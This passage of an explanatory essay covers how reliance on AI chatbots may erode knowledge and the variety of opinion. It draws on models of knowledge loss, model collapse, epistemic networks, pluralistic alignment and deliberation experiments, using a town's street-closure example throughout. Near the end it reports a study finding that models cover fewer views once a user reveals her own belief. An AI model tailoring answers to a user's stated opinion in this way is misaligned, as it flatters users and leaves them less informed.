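where *δ* is the share that goes out of date each year, *e* is people's effort and *λ* is how much each unit of effort adds. If a tenth goes out of date and people add 8 units a year, the stock settles at 80. If AI halves their effort, it settles at 40. The fall can also feed on itself, because people with less general knowledge get less out of investigating their own problems and so put in even less effort.

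How much general knowledge is lost depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the elasticity of effort is above 4, general knowledge can fall to zero and stay there, and that this is the only long-run outcome if AI advice is accurate enough. An elasticity of 4 means that when the reward for effort falls by 10 per cent, people cut their effort by about 34 per cent. Below 4, more accurate advice still shrinks general knowledge but does not create this trap. Even then, under the paper's assumptions, greater accuracy makes people better off only up to a point, beyond which the loss of knowledge harms them more than the better advice helps. Enlarging the community in which people share what they learn always helps.

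These are theorems about a simplified economy, and Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical. Kallel and El Louadi criticise social media posts that presented it as proof that AI will destroy human knowledge. They point out that the paper's most pessimistic results depend on the elasticity, which the paper doesn't estimate. Rules and professional standards may keep the elasticity down. For example, a doctor has to complete years of training however good AI advice becomes.

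The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge of its own. This is a poor assumption for mathematics, where AI can produce new results and software can check them, but a more reasonable one for the high street, where a person has to count the customers. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI contribute some new knowledge in the model, the worst outcome became a low level of general knowledge instead of none.

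The closest real-world evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite research showing that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The theory predicts such a fall, but programmers may also have moved their discussions to private chats and company wikis, or used the time they saved to solve harder problems and publish the solutions. A count of posts on one site can't show whether people are still producing the knowledge or whether it still reaches others who need it.

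### The same data, split among more models

Models can lose knowledge too, in a process called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) shows that when developers train new models indiscriminately on the output of old ones, rare content disappears first.

Chance alone can remove a rare point from a model's output. Suppose 3 per cent of a model's texts about street closures mention the clinic, and each new model learns from 100 texts picked at random from the previous one's output. The share drifts up and down until either every text mentions the clinic or none does. The chance that none will is 97 per cent, and the drift lasts about 27 generations on average. With a million texts per generation, it would last about 270,000 generations, so chance is a minor threat at the scale companies train models. A steady preference for common content could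 eliminate mentions of the clinic much sooner.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models withstand this better than one. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. In each of ten rounds, every copy trained on its share and wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled the new text, then divided it among the copies for the next round. After every round they measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts real Wikipedia text it has not seen, so a lower score is better.

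The single model, which had all the data, did best at first. It had the lowest running average perplexity for three rounds in one model family and two in the other. Over all ten rounds, groups of four models did best in both families. The groups of sixteen started badly because each copy had so little data, but improved as the single model got worse. When Hodel and West repeated the experiment with models nearly three times as large, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to sixteen.

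They suggest that a model learns little from text like its own, but that text from a model with different training can correct its errors. Splitting the data also means that each copy trains on less of the deteriorating text, but in follow-up tests neither the amount of data nor the number of models fully explained the benefit. Two models from different families also did better than two from the same family.

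The experiment differed greatly from real use. The models had 124 to 355 million parameters, while Hodel and West put today's leading models in the trillions. In the main version, machine-written text replaced all the human text after the first round. Companies can instead keep their old human text and add to it, which other research has found keeps the errors within bounds. When Hodel and West made a tenth of the text in each round human-written, the differences between the groups shrank, but the best number of models hardly changed.

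Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a group of models would preserve the patients' objection, or whether the people using them would hold more varied opinions. The result supports using models with different training data, but competition between companies doesn't guarantee that difference. A monoculture exists when most people rely on the same model, or on models that make similar errors. A town whose residents use five brands of chatbot could still be a monoculture, because models from different companies share many of their errors.

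### Sharing results too early

People who do their own research and report it honestly can also settle on the wrong answer together. The philosopher Kevin Zollman models how this happens in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). Members of a community don't know which of their options is best. In each round, they each use the option that currently looks best to them, then update their beliefs on their own results and those of the people they are connected to. If everyone gives up on the best option, nobody tests it again, so the community never discovers its mistake.

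Suppose six towns are considering closing their high streets at weekends. Half of all weekends are good for trade when the street is open. The true figure when it is closed is 60 per cent, but the towns know only that it is either 60 or 40. Each town starts out 65 per cent confident that closure is better and tries it for one weekend. By Bayes' rule, a good weekend multiplies the odds that closure is better by 1.5, and a bad one divides them by 1.5.

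If all six towns share their results, four bad weekends are enough to make every town give up, and the chance of at least four is 18 per cent. Suppose instead that the towns form a ring, and each sees only its own result and those of its two neighbours. A town gives up only if all three weekends were bad, so all six give up only if every weekend was bad, which has a 0.4 per cent chance. Otherwise at least one town carries on, and the rest may try again because of its later results. However, good news also takes longer to spread around the ring.

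Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. Zollman doesn't conclude that people should disagree forever, since people with both strong opinions and few connections may never converge on the better option.

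Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that, across the settings they tried, fewer connections helped only when learning was difficult, with few people, little data in each round and options that were hard to tell apart. The six-town example meets these conditions. But if each town tried closure for 50 weekends before sharing its results, the chance that all six would wrongly give up at that point would be less than one in a thousand, and they would have little reason to withhold results from one another.

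A chatbot that gives every town the same summary of the evidence has much the same effect as full sharing. This could do harm when only a few towns have tried something, because one unlucky run of results might lead every town to give up on it. Once hundreds of towns have reported their results, a shared summary is mostly helpful.

### Depending on a source that you cannot check

Epistemic dependence means relying on a source for beliefs that one cannot check. Everybody does this with doctors, maps and timetables. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. He argues that it is sometimes more rational to defer to experts than to think for oneself. If a resident's own judgements about traffic are right 60 per cent of the time and a chatbot's are right 90 per cent of the time, she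 will usually do better to accept its answer.

Deferring to the chatbot can be sensible for each resident but bad for the town. If all 1,000 defer, their majority is only as reliable as the chatbot, whereas a majority of independent judgements would almost certainly be right. The town needs only some residents to judge independently. If 900 defer and 100 work the question out themselves, the majority among those 100 is right about 97 per cent of the time, provided that their errors are independent and somebody counts their answers separately. Peterson similarly suggests that for every hundred people who read a summary of a book, somebody should read the book and point out what the summary distorts.

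Those people need to remain able to check. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation of Rogers' paradox, in which copying takes less effort than learning but leaves the population no better off, because as more people copy, fewer find out anything new. The paradox remained when people could copy from an AI, but it disappeared when those whose copied answer failed then learned for themselves. Some critics fear that using AI will erode people's ability to do this. Kallel and El Louadi cite an experiment in which people who had written essays with an LLM later did worse without it than people who had never used one. They consider it weak evidence because the study was small and short.

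Dependence also gives power to whoever owns the source. Peter and colleagues argue that if a few LLMs distribute most knowledge, their owners gain the power that mass media once had to decide which topics the public thinks about. An owner could instruct a chatbot to discuss shops before patients whenever someone asks about street closures. Every answer might still be accurate, and residents would have no easy way to notice the change. *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* describes the opposite risk, that AI will enclose each group in a bubble where it hears only its own version of the truth. Both problems are harder to detect when people get their answers privately than when they can all look at the same newspaper front page.

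Encyclopaedias have long been a shared source for millions of people, and many readers repeat their mistakes. But everyone who opens an article sees the same text, so a reader who spots an error can point to it. On Wikipedia she can also look up the sources, see who changed what, and correct the article for every later reader. If she corrects a chatbot, it may change its answer to her but still give other people the original one. A chatbot that cites its sources is easier to check, but this only helps if people open them.

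Scientific consensus is a better precedent for trusting a view that nearly everyone shares. It has authority because scientists used different methods, looked for faults in one another's work, and could build a reputation by proving the majority wrong. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that another person's agreement adds evidence only if she would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Someone who repeats whatever her guru believes doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a chatbot trained to repeat another chatbot's answers. The ulcer case shows that a scientific consensus can be wrong for decades, but that researchers outside it can overturn it if they can still run their own tests.

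The council can judge how much it depends on the chatbot by asking how it would find out if the chatbot were wrong about the ring road. If it still counts the traffic, it will know within days of closing the street. If it stopped counting years ago because the chatbot always gave a figure, it may not find out until the road is full, and it will have no recent counts to compare with.

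## Keeping several views available

A traffic count can show that a chatbot is wrong about the ring road, but it can't settle who should be allowed to drive on the high street once the street closes. Residents need to keep hearing several answers to questions like that, even if most of them ask the same chatbot. To keep several views available, researchers have proposed changing the model, the reports it writes, the way people discuss an issue, or the number of models available.

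### Three aims for one question

Suppose the town decides to close the street at weekends, and the council asks 1,000 residents which vehicles to let through. Sixty per cent would allow only emergency vehicles, 30 per cent would add delivery vans, and 10 per cent would add patients driving to the clinic. The thirty patients suggested the clinic exception, and seventy other residents support it now that they have heard it.

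Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to reflect a range of human views instead of one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions.

Under Overton pluralism, the chatbot presents every reasonable view in its answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policy ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. A resident who asks about the exemptions would read the case for each of the three options.

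Under steerable pluralism, the chatbot answers faithfully from a perspective the user specifies. If she asks for the view of someone who puts access to health care first, it should argue for letting patients through, using reasons that people with that priority would recognise as their own.

Under distributional pluralism, the chatbot gives each answer as often as people in some population do. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write this as

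*P*_M(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*_H(*y* | *x*, *g*)

where *x* is the question, *g* the group of people and *y* an answer. *P*_M is the chance that the model gives that answer, and *P*_H is the share of the group who give it. If 1,000 people each asked the chatbot once, about 600 would read that only emergency vehicles should pass, 300 that vans should too, and 100 that patients should.

One measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |*P*_M − *P*_H|, which is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two sets of proportions equal.

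| | Emergency vehicles only (%) | Add vans (%) | Add patients (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 60 | 30 | 10 | – |
| Model that always gives the majority view | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Model that omits the patients | 65 | 35 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Model that overstates the patients | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.10 |

A model that never mentions the patients can therefore score as well as one that mentions them twice as often as it should. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking separately for answers that a model never gives. They also show that a perfect overall match can hide errors about groups. If 80 per cent of cyclists and 20 per cent of shopkeepers support a plan, and the two groups are the same size, a model that swaps the figures still gets overall support right.

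Matching proportions makes sense for a simulated survey, but it is a strange way to give advice, since six residents in ten would read only the majority's view. Overton pluralism gives every resident the same text, which covers all three options. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that a shift from the first approach to the second explains much of the variety that models appear to lose when developers turn them into chatbots. The chatbots drop irrelevant material and combine in one long answer what the original model would have spread over several.

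### Which views count as reasonable

A chatbot that presents several views on everything will sometimes present a settled fact as a controversy. Sorensen and colleagues try to prevent this false balance by distinguishing correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority accepts it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is "suggestive, but inconclusive" or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it.

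Judging views by their popularity causes trouble when many people are wrong. If 800 residents mistakenly believe that the street breaks the pollution limit, their belief counts as reasonable, and perhaps even as correct. When a claim can be checked, evidence has to override the number of people who believe it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty behind each view, though they note that the LLMs of the time did this badly.

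No measurement can decide which views on the exemptions to include, so somebody has to choose a threshold. Requiring 15 per cent support would exclude the patients' option, while requiring 1 per cent might require the chatbot to list twenty options. Wu and Bodhwani score answers on coverage (the share of people's views that the answer includes) and validity (the share of the answer's views that people hold), which correspond to the recall and precision used to test Consult.

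An answer that lists emergency vehicles, vans and an invented group that wants to admit only electric cars has a coverage of 2/3 and a validity of 2/3. Adding more views can raise coverage, but it lowers validity if nobody holds them. Both scores depend on who drew up the reference list. If officials compile it from a sample of letters that includes none from patients, an answer that omits the clinic can still score perfectly.

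### How training removes the alternatives

As with the river metaphor for time, fine-tuning on a reward model's scores can turn a modest preference into nearly uniform answers. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the change in the odds between two answers:

new odds = old odds × *e*^(*β* × difference in reward)

where *β* is larger when developers let the model move further from its original behaviour. Suppose the original model prefers "emergency vehicles only" to "add patients" by 6 to 1, matching the residents, and the reward model scores the majority's answer just 0.1 higher. With *β* = 10, the odds become about 16 to 1. With *β* = 50, they become about 890 to 1, and the patients' option has practically vanished.

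A narrow default would matter less if users could still get the other views by asking. Dierking and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models towards one side of six cultural-value divides, such as individualism against collectivism, using everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. After a small fraction of one pass through the training questions, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also got worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to. The same happened on topics left out of the training and, later on, in free-form answers.

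When asked which of the two actions expressed the opposing value, the models increasingly chose the wrong one. Their failures to take the other side were mostly not refusals. Training them only to recognise which action matched a given value restored much of their ability to take the other side and left their default mostly unchanged. So a developer may be able to keep a firm default without losing the alternatives. These experiments used deliberately one-sided training, whereas companies mix many objectives, so commercial models may lose much less.

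Dierking and colleagues also propose a different training goal. The developer must choose how often each view should appear, say 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and training then maximises reward while keeping the model close to those shares. The model can still learn to prefer a clear argument for the patients to a muddled one, but it can't raise its score much by dropping such arguments. In their tests, this improved reward on one value divide and moved the model's default on another closer to its target.

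### Consulting smaller community models

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a way to add views without retraining the main model. Researchers fine-tune several small models, each on texts from a different community. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment, and the main model uses the comments according to the aim:

- To show the range of views, it summarises all the comments in one answer.
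- To answer from a stated perspective, it picks the comment that fits best and builds on it.
- To match a population, it works out the chance of each answer once for every comment, and software averages the results using each community's share of the population.

Suppose the town had three community models, and the main model produced these chances after reading their comments:

| Community | Share of town | Emergency only | Add vans | Add patients |
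|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists and walkers | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Traders | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Patients and carers | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Weighted average | | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The weighted average matches the residents exactly. With equal weights, the patients' option would rise to 17 per cent, and splitting the patients' model into two similar ones would raise it further. Wu and Bodhwani point out that no weighting can restore a view missing from every component. In this example, the patients' option would get zero per cent if nobody built their model.

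In the original tests, on models from 2023 and 2024, the method increased the share of relevant values that answers covered by an average of 68.5 per cent. It helped less with steering a model towards a particular group's views. When asked for the most likely answer of a particular American demographic group, ChatGPT was right 53.1 per cent of the time on its own and 56.4 per cent with the community models. Simply telling a model to reflect diverse values did not reliably improve the results and often produced a formulaic "on the one hand, on the other" answer.

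The "communities" were six collections of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. There may be no such collection to represent a resident who needs her car to reach the clinic. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing the committee with one small model trained to give the range of views itself. This would be simpler to run, but it would be harder to add a view that someone notices is missing.

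### How close models come to each aim

The best test of whether an AI's answer covers the range of views is to ask people whether they find their own view in it. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions on politics, work, religion and family. Each participant wrote an opinion on three of the questions, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented that opinion, and voted on other people's opinions. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint, and counted an answer as covering a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 on average.

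The models covered between 35 and 41 per cent of the viewpoints. An answer that satisfied exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 16.9 per cent, which implies that a typical question had about six viewpoints and a typical model covered about two of them. When the researchers weighted viewpoints by how many people held them, seven of the eight models scored below a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group. The models therefore often failed to satisfy people in the majority as well as those in minorities. Some of the shortfall may come from the demanding standard, since people can find their view in an answer and still feel that it got too little space. The newest of these models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

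Mentioning a topic is easier than conveying what people think about it. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and by models, and found that the models covered far more of the topics people raised than of their overall perspectives. A chatbot could likewise mention "access" in every answer about the street without describing someone who can't reach her doctor.

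Steering can produce the same caricatures as simulated surveys. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured the exaggeration in four models. Political leaning explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. The larger models' answers were at least as stereotyped as the smallest one's. A user who relied on such answers to understand the other side would think it more uniform and more distant than it is. It is probably safer to ask for the view of "someone who needs a car to reach the clinic" than for that of "a pensioner", because the first description includes the reason for the view, which the model would otherwise have to guess.

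How a model is asked makes a good deal of difference to how well it matches the proportions of opinion in a group. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared asking models to simulate one person at a time with asking them directly for a group's spread of answers. The direct request came closer to the real average in 72.7 per cent of 1,680 cases and reproduced the spread fairly well, while the simulated individuals agreed with one another too much. But these questions came from a national survey, and a model has much less to go on when it estimates what one town thinks about delivery vans.

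### Reports that keep dissent with its reasons

A report can preserve disagreement without any change to the model. Courts have long published dissenting opinions beside the majority's, with the dissenting judges' names and reasons. The council's version might look like this, with the number who gave each reason in brackets:

| Position | Residents | Most common reason | What they would accept instead |
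|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicles only | 600 | Every exemption makes the street less safe (420) | A few vehicles at walking pace |
| Add delivery vans | 300 | Shops can't restock by hand (240) | Deliveries before 8 a.m. |
| Add patients | 100 | Some people can reach the clinic only by car (85) | A free shuttle from the car park |

A councillor who sees only 60, 30 and 10 per cent will probably go with the majority. The last column shows her that early deliveries and a shuttle might satisfy nearly everyone. The table also gives separate counts for people who hold a position and people who gave a particular reason for it, so the council can't present 100 supporters as 100 people who depend on their cars.

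An experiment by Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, suggests that hearing people's reasons has an effect that seeing their level of support doesn't. They recorded interviews with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about hiring foreign workers. Then 44 students drafted policies on both subjects and tried to maximise the interviewees' support, as predicted by an LLM. Some students saw only how predicted support shifted with each draft. The others could also click on an interviewee and hear a recording, about a minute long, of that person explaining their position.

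Students who heard the reasons and students who saw only the numbers both ended with about 70 to 75 per cent predicted support. But on a scale from 0 to 1 for acknowledging other perspectives, the drafts of students who heard the reasons averaged 0.59, compared with 0.31 for the others. An organiser who judged drafts by support alone would have missed this difference. One student who saw only the numbers admitted "trying to convolute the statement" to win support.

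The sample was small. The LLM's predictions matched the interviewees' own stated positions 82 per cent of the time, and it chose clips to support its predictions. When a prediction is wrong, the listener hears a real person apparently defending a view that person doesn't hold. A council using this method should ask some of the people behind each row of its table whether the row is right.

### Tools for the discussion itself

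A report can only include arguments that somebody has raised. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) built a bot to supply missing ones. They surveyed 66 experts to compile a list of arguments about using AI in health care. Groups of four or five people then discussed the subject online for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, an LLM compared the conversation with the list, and the bot posted one missing argument, chosen at random, in a message beginning "Have you considered".

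In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups with the bot averaged 16.2 distinct arguments and groups without it averaged 14.7. In the second, with 2,611 people, groups averaged 15.4 without the bot, 17.4 when it appeared as a moderator and 16.6 when it appeared as an AI moderator. The second experiment found no clear effect when the bot posed as an ordinary participant. The gain of one or two arguments is smaller than the three the bot raised, so people may mostly have been responding to its prompts, which would still be useful if one of the prompts was about the clinic.

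The bot didn't make participation more equal, and in the second experiment people in most of the groups with a bot rated the discussion as less representative. Perhaps hearing an argument that came from no particular person reminded them who was absent. The bot is also limited to the points on its list, so if the experts all drive, or all live near the clinic, it will never raise the patients' problem. The council could build its list from residents' letters instead, and have the bot say how many residents made each point.

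Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tried preparing people for group discussion. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or police use of facial recognition. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and how an opponent might reason, without arguing for either side. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

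Groups that had reflected with the chatbot had better discussions than the control groups, by 0.31 standard deviations on an index of how well members justified their positions, respected counterarguments and sought consensus. About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median control group. Reflecting alone had no detectable effect on the index. The improvement came from groups whose members disagreed at the start.

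The same LLM guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it might have favoured people who had picked up its way of arguing. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another model and with human judgements of 108 messages, and found good agreement. That makes a large distortion less likely, though neither check tests for this bias.

Opinions also converged most in the groups that had used the chatbot. During the discussion, the distance between a group's two most extreme members, on a seven-point scale, shrank by 0.56 points in those groups, by 0.45 in groups whose members had reflected alone, and by 0.37 in the control groups. Anyone worried about uniform opinion might conclude that the better discussions also reduced the variety of views.

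The evidence for that is weak. The main results include no test of whether the three figures differ by more than chance. They also cover only the period after the reflection, by which time chatbot users had already changed their positions more than the others. If reflection first moved some members apart, a larger narrowing afterwards could have left them no closer together than anyone else. Over the whole session, individuals moved by nearly the same amount in all three conditions (0.73 to 0.79 points), and the average direction of movement didn't depend on the chatbot. Li and colleagues could settle this by reporting the range of opinion in each group before the reflection and after the discussion, and counting the distinct reasons people gave at both times.

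### Several models instead of one

A company could adopt all these methods and still decide which views its chatbot shows. People who call for several independent models want to divide that power.

Using more models brings in more views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of their eight models satisfied the people who held it. Together, the models covered 68.7 per cent of viewpoints, compared with 41 per cent for the best single model, but nearly a third were still missing. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) found that each additional model added less in creative tasks such as writing Harry Potter stories. Several small open models together still covered less of the range of human work than one modest sample from other people did. Extra models help most when they learn from different material, as they did in Hodel and West's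 experiment on collapse.

Community governance could supply that difference. In *Modular Pluralism*, researchers chose the communities' texts, and no community approved the result. Under community governance, a patients' association could select the texts, test the answers and withdraw the model if it misrepresented patients. Fine-tuning a small model is cheap enough to make this plausible. However, the association's officers could misrepresent its quieter members, just as a chatbot might.

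Others, including the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, want public institutions to build models alongside the commercial ones. Switzerland has something close to this in Apertus, a model that two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025 with open training data. Public ownership makes a model easier to inspect and lets voters hold someone accountable for it, but a government also has views it wants people to hold. Companies can seek public input too. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a model's principles. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that nobody had directly tested whether such methods make a model's answers represent more views.

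Laws can encourage or discourage variety. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires some large technology companies to offer users a choice of browsers and search engines, and a legislature could extend that approach to chatbots. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Neutrality differs from pluralism because an answer can seem neutral by leaving out every minority view. In Poole-Dayan's data, models that people judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41), but the comparison included only seven models, so this could easily be due to chance.

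The most awkward objection to a market of many models is that people may each pick one that agrees with them. If the groups of 600, 300 and 100 all did so, the answers across the town would match its opinions perfectly, but nobody would read a view she didn't already hold. Something similar can happen within a single model. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the views in about 1,200 Reddit threads, and found that the answers covered fewer of those views once the user had revealed her own belief. Reddit's users are not typical of the public, but that matters less here because the comparison is between answers to the same question with and without the user's belief.

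Residents therefore need one place where they can compare different chatbots' answers. The council could ask the most popular chatbots the question about exemptions, with and without stating an opinion, and publish the answers side by side. It could print its own table of positions and reasons next to them, so that residents can see what their chatbots left out.
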